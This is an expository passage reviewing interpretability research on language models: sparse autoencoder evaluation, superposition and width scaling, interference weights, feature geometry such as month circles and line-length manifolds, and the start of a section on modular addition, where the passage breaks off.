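Researchers usually judge latents by whether people or other language models can interpret them. In one common test, a language model writes a description of a latent from examples that activate it, and a language model then uses the description to pick out further examples. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on sparse autoencoders for the Pythia models, an open family, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several altered versions:

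- models with every weight replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- models with random weights but the original token vectors;
- the original models before any training;
- a control in which a token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. A high average score therefore doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

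A likely reason is that text is already sparse before a network processes it. Even an untrained model gives each token its own fixed vector, and the vocabulary is much larger than the model's width, so each input is one of many overlapping directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W preserves this structure, because if x = Dz for a sparse z, then Wx = (WD)z, which combines new directions using the same sparse z. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers can make activations look sparser, and they left open which effect matters more.

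In earlier comparisons, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and a 2024 study of chess-playing transformers found much more meaningful structure in trained ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap was also wider in their smallest models and narrowed as the models grew, and that useful concepts in board games need not be rare in the way that words are. They did find a difference that was not reflected in the scores, which was that the latents of later layers in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas most latents in random models still responded to only one or a few. This suggests that training adds more abstract features, although the spread over tokens is only a rough measure of abstraction.

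Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder rather than the language model. In their most successful baseline, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This baseline scored close to ordinary sparse autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts with single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

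Even under this restriction, however, the baseline could learn a good deal. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have an overlap of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically overlap by only about 1/√2304, or 0.02. With completely frozen directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in one of the architectures the share of the activations' variance that the copy captured fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Concept detection scores hardly fell, which makes it the weakest of these tests. With tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

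To check recovery directly, Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some features were much more common than others, all four architectures captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. When all features were equally common, the best architecture, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none.

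This test is demanding because interference is high. For random directions, 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce interference with a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45, against a signal of about one. The same estimate for Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents, is 0.26. The experiment still shows that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the features are correct, even when the data fit the toy model exactly.

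Repeated training runs also produce different sets of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. They recommend treating the features as a useful decomposition of the activations, without assuming that they are the ones the model uses.

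In 2026 researchers still use and improve sparse autoencoders, but they claim less for them than before. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the latents contributing most to the activations were less interpretable and more redundant than the others, which averaging over all latents hides. Shi and colleagues conclude that recovered features can help monitor and steer a model in particular settings, but that explaining its behaviour requires changing a feature and measuring the effect. Results from sparse autoencoders thus support the view that activations contain many sparse, overlapping directions, but they have not established how many features a model has or how much of the overlap comes from training.

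### Overlap, width and loss

A language model must represent a known number of items at its output, one for each token in its vocabulary. Its final matrix, the language model head, has a row for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the last hidden vector. Typical models fit more than 50,000 rows into at most a few thousand dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that none of these rows had shrunk to zero in the models they examined. If tokens count as features, the first prediction therefore holds, though this is unsurprising because designers choose a vocabulary much larger than the width.

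Liu and colleagues asked whether the crowding explains why wider models have a lower loss. They changed the toy autoencoder so that the i-th most common feature appeared with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, where a larger α meant a steeper drop from common to rare features. They also used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay eliminated the directions of rare features, while a reversed version pushed every direction towards length one.

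In weak superposition, a network of width m stores roughly the m most common features and drops the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features:

Σ_{i>m} 1/i^α ≈ m^(1−α) / (α − 1), for α > 1

The loss therefore falls as 1/m^(α−1), at a rate that depends entirely on the data. In strong superposition, the network stores every feature and the loss comes from interference. The squared error grows with the squared overlaps between feature directions, which average about 1/m when many directions are evenly spread. The loss should then fall as 1/m, regardless of the feature frequencies.

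Very uneven frequencies change the result. At most m(m+1)/2 directions can all overlap equally, and in the trained networks about m²/2 features had long, well-separated directions. The rarer features crowded together with larger overlaps. Their total frequency is proportional to (m²)^(1−α), which falls as 1/m^(2(α−1)). Combining the two cases, Liu and colleagues found that the loss in strong superposition fell approximately as 1/m raised to the power

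max{1, 2(α − 1)}

The formulas give the following reductions in loss from doubling the width.

| Frequency exponent α | Weak superposition: exponent | Loss reduction | Strong superposition: exponent | Loss reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 13% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 29% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 43% | 1.6 | 67% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 2 | 75% |

The rule for strong superposition is empirical, and Liu and colleagues state that they analysed the toy model without solving it. In a sum of two fixed power laws, the slower one eventually dominates, so the exponent would be the smaller of the two. They suggest that training reduces whichever part would otherwise slow the decline, but they could not derive where the switch occurs. In a second set of networks, wide enough for all features to have well-separated directions, the exponent for large α was below 2(α − 1). The exponent of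 about one for less uneven frequencies was more robust, and also appeared in networks with 10,240 features whose frequencies followed an exponential, a power law or a straight line.

Liu and colleagues compared the theory with four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between rows of the language model head was roughly 1/m, where m is the model's width. At a width of 4096, the typical overlap is therefore about 1/64, an angle of about 89 degrees. Doubling the width would reduce the overlap only to about 1/91.

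This agreement is weak evidence. The measurements were noisy enough that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them, and directions chosen at random also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The result makes it unlikely that the vocabulary occupies only a small part of the available space, but it can't show that training arranged the rows to reduce interference.

The loss provides a better test. Liu and colleagues measured it on four collections of text and fitted a common power law in the width m, plus a separate constant for each combination of model family and text. The loss above these constants fell as 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, from DeepMind's 2022 study of how to divide computing power between model size and data, they inferred α from the number of parameters, N. The loss falls as 1/N^0.35 and N grows as m^2.52, which gives α = 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values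 are close to the predicted value of 1, but about two margins of error below it.

Token frequencies have an α close to 1. At that value, the weak-superposition formula predicts almost no benefit from extra width, while the strong-superposition rule predicts an exponent of one. Within the toy model, the losses therefore clearly fit strong superposition better. But this comparison treats tokens as the features, and a language model also represents grammar, facts and topics whose frequencies nobody has measured.

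### Width or depth

Wider models usually have more layers too, so part of the benefit attributed to width may come from depth. The toy model has no layers to process its features. Liu and colleagues argued that in well-proportioned models, the losses due to limited width and limited depth should be similar and fall together. They expected depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where designers seemed to add mainly layers.

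Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, later tried to separate the two effects. For a model of width m with ℓ layers, after enough training, they proposed

L = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where L₀ is the loss that remains because text is not fully predictable. With the exponents fixed at one, the formula fitted losses from the Pythia and Chinchilla models. The Pythia fit estimated three coefficients from six models, and Liu and Gore call its evidence on width and depth less conclusive. The Chinchilla data covered more shapes and supported the formula better. In a third family, Farseer, depth grows in exact proportion to width, so 1/ℓ and 1/m are proportional and no fit can tell them apart. The same problem affects any family whose models keep roughly the same shape as they grow.

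This follow-up shares two researchers with the original study, so it is not an independent replication. A separate group, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), took the 1/width result as motivation for *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* but did not test it. They trained small language models of 152 shapes, with up to 50 million parameters, and found that the best depth grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. Since parameter count is roughly proportional to depth times width squared, the best width grows only as the power 0.27. Liu and Gore's formula implies a power of one third for both. The disagreement may not extend to large models, because the formula is meant to hold only when width and depth are large.

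Other theories explain the same decline in loss without superposition. In many of them, a model learns common patterns before rare ones, and the loss follows a power law because the patterns' frequencies do. A more direct test of the superposition account would vary the width and the feature frequencies separately and check whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss. So far, the exponent fits the superposition account, but the data do not show that interference causes the decline.

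### Interference weights

The overlap between features also affects how researchers read a network's connections. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one interpretable component on another. Because the matrices between components pass through a narrow space, a network can't set all its virtual weights independently, and some will be large only as a side effect of others. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights.

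Their note, which Anthropic published in July 2025, demonstrates the problem by reinterpreting the original toy autoencoder. The network has to pass each feature to its own output, so the ideal circuit connects each feature only to itself. In a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the matrix WᵀW contains 10,000 virtual weights, of which only 100 belong to that circuit. The other 9,900 are interference weights, and they cannot all be zero. When Olah and colleagues trained two copies from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

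Researchers can't always filter out interference weights by ignoring all small weights. In a second toy network, trained to imitate a more complicated circuit, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues say an interference weight could be defined either as the difference between an observed weight and its ideal value, or as a weight whose removal does not raise the loss. Only the second definition can be applied directly to a language model, because the ideal values there are unknown. They asked readers to treat the whole note as preliminary work, with low confidence in every claim.

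In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same effect in a transformer trained on real text. Their model has one layer, 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalization steps, so most direct effects reduce to fixed products of matrices. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a network that resembles a sparse autoencoder and reproduces the layer's output through 4,096 sparse features. They then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores.

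The expansion produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. For example, the 16.8 million direct connections from input tokens to output tokens (4,096 × 4,096) come from two matrices that contain only 2.1 million numbers in total.

In one example, the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which it reads as several tokens. After the token "IN", the correct next token is "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. The model still predicts "E" because the contributions from attention and the MLP layer outweigh the error. None of the three paths (virtual weights, attention and the MLP layer) ranks "E" first on its own, but all three score it fairly high, which gives it the highest total.

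Turner and colleagues used two measures to distinguish such weights from useful ones. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove a weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists the amounts that the weight adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and Var_p is their variance under the model's output probabilities. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the score of a token with probability 0.0001, and another adds 0.5 to the score of a token with probability 0.3. On that input, the formula gives 0.0002 for the first weight and 0.026 for the second. The second weight is smaller but has over a hundred times the effect because its token is much more likely to come next. The connection from "IN" to "utions" had about a thousandth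 of the effect of the strongest connections from "IN".

Some large virtual weights are informative. For a feature that responded to Chinese text, the largest weights correctly favoured pieces of Chinese characters, but for one that responded to the ends of words in French and other European languages, they pointed to Arabic script and had little effect. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Sorting by effectiveness separated them better. In a sample from the whole model, the most effective weights were all helpful, though helpful and harmful weights remained mixed in the middle range.

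### What remains after pruning

Researchers identify interference weights in order to remove them. On an optimistic view of superposition, a trained network is a compressed version of a larger network with few connections, and removing the interference should reveal circuits simple enough to read. Turner and colleagues tested this by deleting virtual weights, starting with the least effective. Deleting 70% of them raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms), which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1% on average. Deleting 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats, which lowers that probability by at most about 10% on average.

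Removing 85% of the virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, close to the original 2.9 million, performance suffered badly.

Choosing the weights to delete more carefully would probably not solve the problem. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights had a positive average helpfulness. Some of these were positive by chance, because a weight with no real effect can measure as slightly helpful. But even among weights whose helpfulness was statistically clear, the share was in the tens of percent. The model therefore contains tens of millions of helpful virtual weights, far more than it has parameters.

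This does not contradict superposition, which allows a small network to approximate a much larger one, but it undermines the hope that a small, sparse circuit will appear once the interference is gone. Turner and colleagues blame their choice of components. The same computation may need many weights between individual tokens but few between groups of tokens, such as languages or parts of speech. They have not yet found components that make the network sparse. Another possibility is that much of what a one-layer model learns really is dense. Its direct path resembles a table of which tokens tend to follow which, and in ordinary text a great many pairs are at least slightly more or less likely than average.

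By their estimate, 2.43% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and 13.6% account for 99%. Keeping only the 2.43% would leave about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters, which might be manageable if most of them were easy to interpret. But these totals sum the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect.

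Measuring how much every virtual weight helped took too much computation even in this tiny model. A production model with ten million features could have 100 trillion connections between pairs of them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, Anthropic had earlier found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. It suspected that these were interference but had not measured their effect on the loss. Its researchers have instead relied mainly on attribution graphs, which leave out most interference because they trace only the connections that matter for a single prompt. Each graph therefore explains only one prompt.

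## How real word statistics arrange features

Most solutions of the superposition autoencoder assume that features are independent, in which case the network does best to spread their directions apart. In language models, however, Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues found that the directions of related features cluster together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2025) found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles.

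Words in real text are strongly correlated. "January" appears near "February" more often than near "August", and "December" often appears near "Christmas". In 2026, researchers built these statistics into two small models, one of which has a closed-form solution.

### The autoencoder on real text

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues but replaced its artificial features with words. Each input is a bag of words, a list of the words that appear in a passage, regardless of order. The vocabulary is the 10,000 most common words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding prepositions and similar function words. The training data has about 1.6 million passages, each covering 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The true features are therefore known, as in the original toy model,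 but their correlations come from real text.

When features are correlated, interference can help. Suppose two features always appear together with the same value x, and the network has one hidden dimension. With W = [1/√2, 1/√2] and no bias, each output is

x/2 + x/2 = x

Half of each output is interference from the other feature, but each output still matches its input exactly. The weights are the same as in McGrath's averaging solution, which failed to separate the two features when they were independent.

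The same thing can happen with many features. Suppose n features vary along only m independent directions, where m is the width of the network. A linear autoencoder can then copy them all perfectly by projecting onto those m directions. The interference on output i is exactly

(1 − |W_i|²) x_i

which is the part of the signal that the feature's own direction leaves out. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, because a decoder without a ReLU can recover the features.

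Weight decay favours this solution because it needs smaller weights. The sum of all squared weights equals the sum of the diagonal entries of WᵀW, which is m for a projection onto m dimensions. If the network instead gives each of the n features a direction of about length one and relies on the ReLU to remove the interference, the sum is about n. With 10,000 words and a width of 200, the second solution has fifty times the total squared weight of the first. Real text only approximately fits into a few directions, so the trained networks combined the two methods, using the ReLU and a negative bias to suppress the remaining harmful interference.

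The geometry depends on the network's width. In a small experiment with 12 artificial "months" that had cyclic correlations, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle at widths below six. At widths from six to ten, it arranged them in antipodal pairs. Six is the smallest width that can hold twelve features this way. At width twelve, each feature had its own perpendicular direction.

On real text, a network of width 200 formed distinct clusters of related words, such as sports or proper names. The clusters were weaker at width 800, but weight decay brought them back. Different groups of words lost their structure at different widths. The months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the rarer Roman numerals still lay in order. By the researchers' threshold, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words at width 800, and another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear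 decoder. More than half of the vocabulary met neither condition.

The word "Beatles" shows how the two methods work together. The network hardly reproduced it when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the network captured more than half of its variance because words such as the band members' surnames contributed to the output. Context improved the reproduction in 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without it, the negative bias and the ReLU kept the output for "Beatles" low.

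Here the network partly inferred words from their context, and even the words it reconstructed worst fell into sensible groups. A direction in a language model could therefore sit among its semantic neighbours yet carry little information about its own feature.

The linear autoencoder has an exact solution, but Prieto and colleagues have no formula for when a ReLU network will rely on helpful interference rather than filtering. They also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is closer to the bag-of-words task than to predicting the next word.

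### A word-embedding model with a formula

Word-embedding models such as word2vec give each word a single vector, learned only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) used this simplicity to derive the shapes that researchers had observed in language models.

Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j appear together within a short window of text. If the words were independent, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The model depends on the normalized difference between the two:

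M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

This number lies between −2 and 2. It is 1 for a pair that appears three times as often as expected by chance. It stays close to the logarithm of P_ij/(P_i P_j), a standard measure of association, which is 1.10 for that pair.

An earlier result from 2025 showed that training word2vec is approximately the same as choosing the matrix of word vectors W, with one row per word, to minimize

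|WWᵀ − M|²

The dot product of two word vectors should therefore match the association between the words. The columns of the best W are the eigenvectors of M with the largest positive eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. In general, these eigenvectors have to be computed numerically, but they have an explicit formula if M has enough symmetry.

Karkada and colleagues assume translation symmetry. For the months, this means that M_ij depends only on the interval between months i and j, so January and March are associated as strongly as August and October. December and January count as neighbours because the year wraps around.

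### Working out the month circle

Number the months from 0 to 11, and let C(r) be the association between two months that are r months apart. The part of M that concerns the months is then a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above it shifted by one place. To find its eigenvectors, try the wave cos(2πkj/12), which completes k cycles over the year. Multiplying it by the matrix gives, for month j,

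Σ_r C(r) cos(2πk(j + r)/12)

The formula for the cosine of a sum splits this into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part cancels, because an interval of r months forwards has the same association as r months backwards. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a constant:

λ_k = Σ_r C(r) cos(2πkr/12)

The wave is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue λ_k. The same argument works for sin(2πkj/12) and gives the same eigenvalue, so sines and cosines come in pairs, except at k = 0, where the wave is constant, and k = 6, where it alternates between plus and minus.

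For real months, Karkada and colleagues found that the association decays roughly exponentially with the interval. As an example, suppose that it halves with each month, counting repeated trips around the year. January's associations, starting with itself, are then about 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.03, after which they rise again towards December. With q = ½ the sum has a closed form:

λ_k = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(2πk/12) + q²)

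Subtracting the average month vector removes the constant wave. The others have the following sizes.

| Cycles per year, k | Eigenvalue | Number of dimensions | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 2 | 43% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 2 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1 | 4% |

In the two leading dimensions, month j has the coordinates

√(λ₁/6) cos(30°j) and √(λ₁/6) sin(30°j)

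In the first two dimensions, the months lie on a circle of radius 0.57, with neighbouring months 30 degrees apart. In the next two, they go around a smaller circle, of radius 0.41, twice a year. A plot of the first three dimensions therefore shows a ring that rises and falls twice, like the edge of a saddle. Researchers had already seen this shape in language models and nicknamed it the "Pringle".

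The symmetry guarantees only that the months lie on circles. The once-a-year circle is the largest because C(r) decays smoothly. If months were associated mainly with those half a year away, the largest waves would have an even number of cycles per year, and January and July would land on the same point.

Historical years do not wrap around in this way, and having a first and last year complicates the mathematics. Karkada and colleagues could still solve the problem for an exponential decay in the limit of very many years. The coordinates are again waves, but their frequencies are not whole numbers, and the years form an open curve with ripples in its higher dimensions.

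A linear probe, which reads out a quantity as a weighted sum of activations, can also recover a year or a map coordinate from a curved shape because a sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. For evenly spaced points on a wrapped line, Karkada and colleagues proved that the ten slowest frequencies leave at most about 6% of the coordinate's variance unexplained. The corresponding error shrinks more slowly for map positions, which have two coordinates.

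### Tests on embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues computed M from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The associations between months did depend mostly on the interval between them, and they followed the exponential curve closely except for each month's association with itself. This mismatch does not change the eigenvectors, because adding the same number to every diagonal entry only shifts every eigenvalue by that number.

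The word vectors had the predicted shapes. The months formed a circle, apart from "May", whose other meaning as a verb displaced it. The researchers left "May" out when they computed the main directions. When they treated each of the 365 calendar dates as a single word, pairs of dimensions traced the predicted looping curves. The years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that they are not interchangeable with their neighbours, which slightly breaks the symmetry.

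The simplest solution assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia it has about as many negative as positive ones. A more general version of the theory allows for them. The fitted curve still predicted the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, though usually not their absolute sizes.

Karkada and colleagues gave the large language model Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activations at the last token. The months again formed a circle and the years a rippled curve. When the prompt included the surrounding sentence, "May" moved towards its proper place from layer to layer. Without the sentence, the distortion remained. A model that gives each word one fixed vector cannot make this correction.

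Some of the structure in Gemma came from tokenization rather than meaning. The model reads years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations. For US states, the strongest direction separated two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names. Once the researchers set that direction aside, the leading patterns varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts. The text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma showed similar patterns for the states.

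These comparisons support the predicted shapes, but they are mostly visual, and the associations came from Wikipedia, not from Gemma's own training data. They also do not show whether the model uses the shapes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, using Llama 3.1 8B, where they found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours. When they moved the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the position along the curve affects the output. Researchers call such curves and surfaces feature manifolds, though Bhalla and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope". Sparse autoencoders tend to break such a curve into many local pieces, which makes the shape hard to see from single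 features.

### A circle without its own statistics

The derivation suggests that the circle depends on the associations between the months themselves. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every month-to-month entry of M to zero, as if the months occurred independently, and leaving all other entries unchanged. In their paper's summary, they describe removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but in the experiment they edited the matrix rather than the text.

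The months still formed a circle in the right order when the vectors had 1,000 dimensions, far fewer than the 25,000 words. The dot products between the months' vectors were also close to the associations that the researchers had erased.

The information survived in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects many observed ones. Here it is the time of year, t. A seasonal word i has a favourite time t_i, and its probability rises and falls around it:

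P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i))

The function g is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives an association that depends only on t_i − t_j. The translation symmetry, previously an assumption, therefore follows from seasonal variation.

This model also explains the robustness. If N words are seasonal, the largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, because all the words contribute to the same few waves. Erasing the month-to-month entries changes only a 12 by 12 block of M. Each entry of M lies between −2 and 2, so this can shift an eigenvalue by at most 24, however large N is. With enough seasonal words, the change is too small to disturb the leading waves, which are the only ones a model with limited dimensions keeps.

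In a smaller test, the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers picked the seasonal words by how closely their vectors matched those of the months, so the test shows that a few words carry the information, but not how common such words are. They also did not train a language model on text without the month pairs. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) ran a similar experiment on word analogies. They deleted the sentences containing the related word pairs, and the word vectors could still be used to complete the analogies.

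Both small models arrange the months in a circle at moderate widths, but for different reasons. The autoencoder has to reproduce each word separately, so with enough dimensions it makes the months perpendicular to one another and the circle disappears. The embedding model has to reproduce the associations between words, so extra dimensions do not remove the circle. Comparing language models of different widths, which neither paper did, might show which account describes them better.

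### From circles to chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the solution to other symmetries. The paper describes each symmetry as a group, a set of operations such as shifts or rotations that can be combined and undone. If the associations between words stay the same under every operation in the group, the word vectors consist of the group's version of sines and cosines.

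The month calculation was first repeated on a smaller Wikipedia collection. The average association at each interval between months explained 87% of the variation among individual pairs. The typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees in the main circle, compared with a predicted 30, and 66 degrees in the second, compared with a predicted 60.

Chords in Johann Sebastian Bach's 371 chorales have a larger symmetry, which combines transposition and inversion. Transposition moves every chord up or down by the same number of semitones, and inversion turns major chords into minor ones and reverses their order. For the 24 major and minor chords, associations unchanged by both operations explained 82% of the variation. In the leading plane, the predicted vectors closely matched the actual ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

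In this plane, the chords form the circle of fifths, where neighbours are seven semitones apart. The plane corresponds to the wave with k = 5 in the month calculation, so each semitone moves a chord 150 degrees around the circle. Seven semitones make 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords that far apart in pitch sit next to each other. Chords form a cycle of twelve, as months do, but their leading wave is a fast one rather than the slowest.

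In the third case, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) had found in *Sky Sphere Representation in Language Models* that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere. The counterparts of sines and cosines on a sphere are the spherical harmonics. The three simplest are the coordinates of a point in space, which would produce the observed sphere, but the theory predicts that more complicated ones follow. Storan and colleagues found them in the predicted order in Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, and in four of the six other models they examined.

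This result is stronger evidence about the activations than about word statistics. The theorems concern word embeddings, so for the language model the researchers used similarities between activations in place of associations between words. Averaging those similarities by angular distance explained about half of their variation. To find a source for the pattern in text, the researchers searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four whose word associations matched the real positions of the stars. Those four showed a weaker version of the sphere. Because the researchers selected the books for that match, the search shows that some text contains the pattern, but not that the models learned it from such text.

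Months, chords and stars were chosen because they have this kind of symmetry, but Storan and colleagues note that many families of words will not have it.

### Line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Some curved representations encode quantities that the text never states. To predict line breaks in a document with a fixed line width, a language model needs a count of the characters already on the current line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps this count.

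The average activations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. In one prompt, replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count, using only those six dimensions, changed the model's prediction of a line break. Removing the six dimensions raised the loss mainly where a line break came next.

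The vectors for nearby counts were similar. At larger distances the similarity became negative, then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and explain it with the same mathematics as the month circle. Suppose 150 points lie on a circle and each should be similar only to its close neighbours. The matrix of desired similarities is circulant, so its eigenvectors are again sines and cosines. In a space with few dimensions, the best approximation keeps only the largest waves.

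For a very narrow peak, all waves have about the same size. Keeping five dimensions leaves the constant and the two slowest pairs, and the similarity between points at angle θ is

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This equals 1 at θ = 0, falls to −0.25 at about 104 degrees and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The ringing is thus a form of interference, caused by fitting a sharp pattern into too few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points in six dimensions that attracted their neighbours and repelled all others, and the points settled into a curve with the same ringing.

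The real curve is not perfectly symmetric. Features for large counts cover wider ranges than those for small counts, so a shift along the line changes the pattern. Even so, sines and cosines explained at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible directions did. The follow-up *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also found features in open models that respond to a limited range of positions. Individual token activations can be much noisier than averages. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an idealized helix explained only 18% of the variance among individual token activations for counts from 20 to 300.

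Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses the extra dimensions to detect the end of a line. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width. Their attention then peaks when only a few characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this would not work if the count lay along a single direction, because a dot product would then multiply the two numbers, and the result would keep growing instead of peaking where they nearly match.

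### What word statistics leave unexplained

The Persian Rug solution assumed permutation symmetry, which rules out the month circle. If any two months could be swapped without changing the statistics, every pair would have the same association c. With a self-association of one, all eleven eigenvalues apart from the constant wave's would equal 1 − c, so none of those waves would dominate. The twelve months would be equally far apart, in no order. Translation symmetry is a weaker assumption because it only requires the statistics to stay the same when all the months shift together. It allows January to be closer to February than to August, as it is in real text.

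Even where the weaker symmetry holds, it describes words outside any particular sentence, so it does not explain how Gemma uses context to correct the position of "May". Karkada and colleagues also say that their theory does not yet cover the geometry of nested categories, such as kinds of animals.

Some circles and maps also arise when the data contain no correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to name the compass direction from one US city to another, choosing the pairs so that no two cities were correlated. The network still learned the map because the task required the coordinates, and a linear probe could read off the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions that encoded the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions.

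A circle in a language model could come from the statistics of the text or from the computation the model performs. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the circle matches how the words occur together. Both explanations may apply to the months, because their co-occurrence statistics are cyclic and a question such as which month comes five months after November calls for cyclic arithmetic.

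## Modular addition: a network whose weights can be written down

In modular addition, the count starts again after a fixed number, as it does with months. Five months after November is April, because 11 + 5 = 16, which is 4 past 12. Researchers train networks to compute (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and p is usually a prime. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a one in that number's position and zeros elsewhere, so the input doesn't show which numbers are neighbours. The network scores every possible answer c, and the answer with the highest score is its output.

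The complete addition table has only p² entries, so researchers can check a trained network on every input it could ever receive.

### Reverse-engineering a trained transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. It soon fitted those pairs and, after a long delay, also answered the others correctly. The researchers then worked out how. The algorithm they proposed uses a few frequencies w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number, and has three steps for each:

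1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
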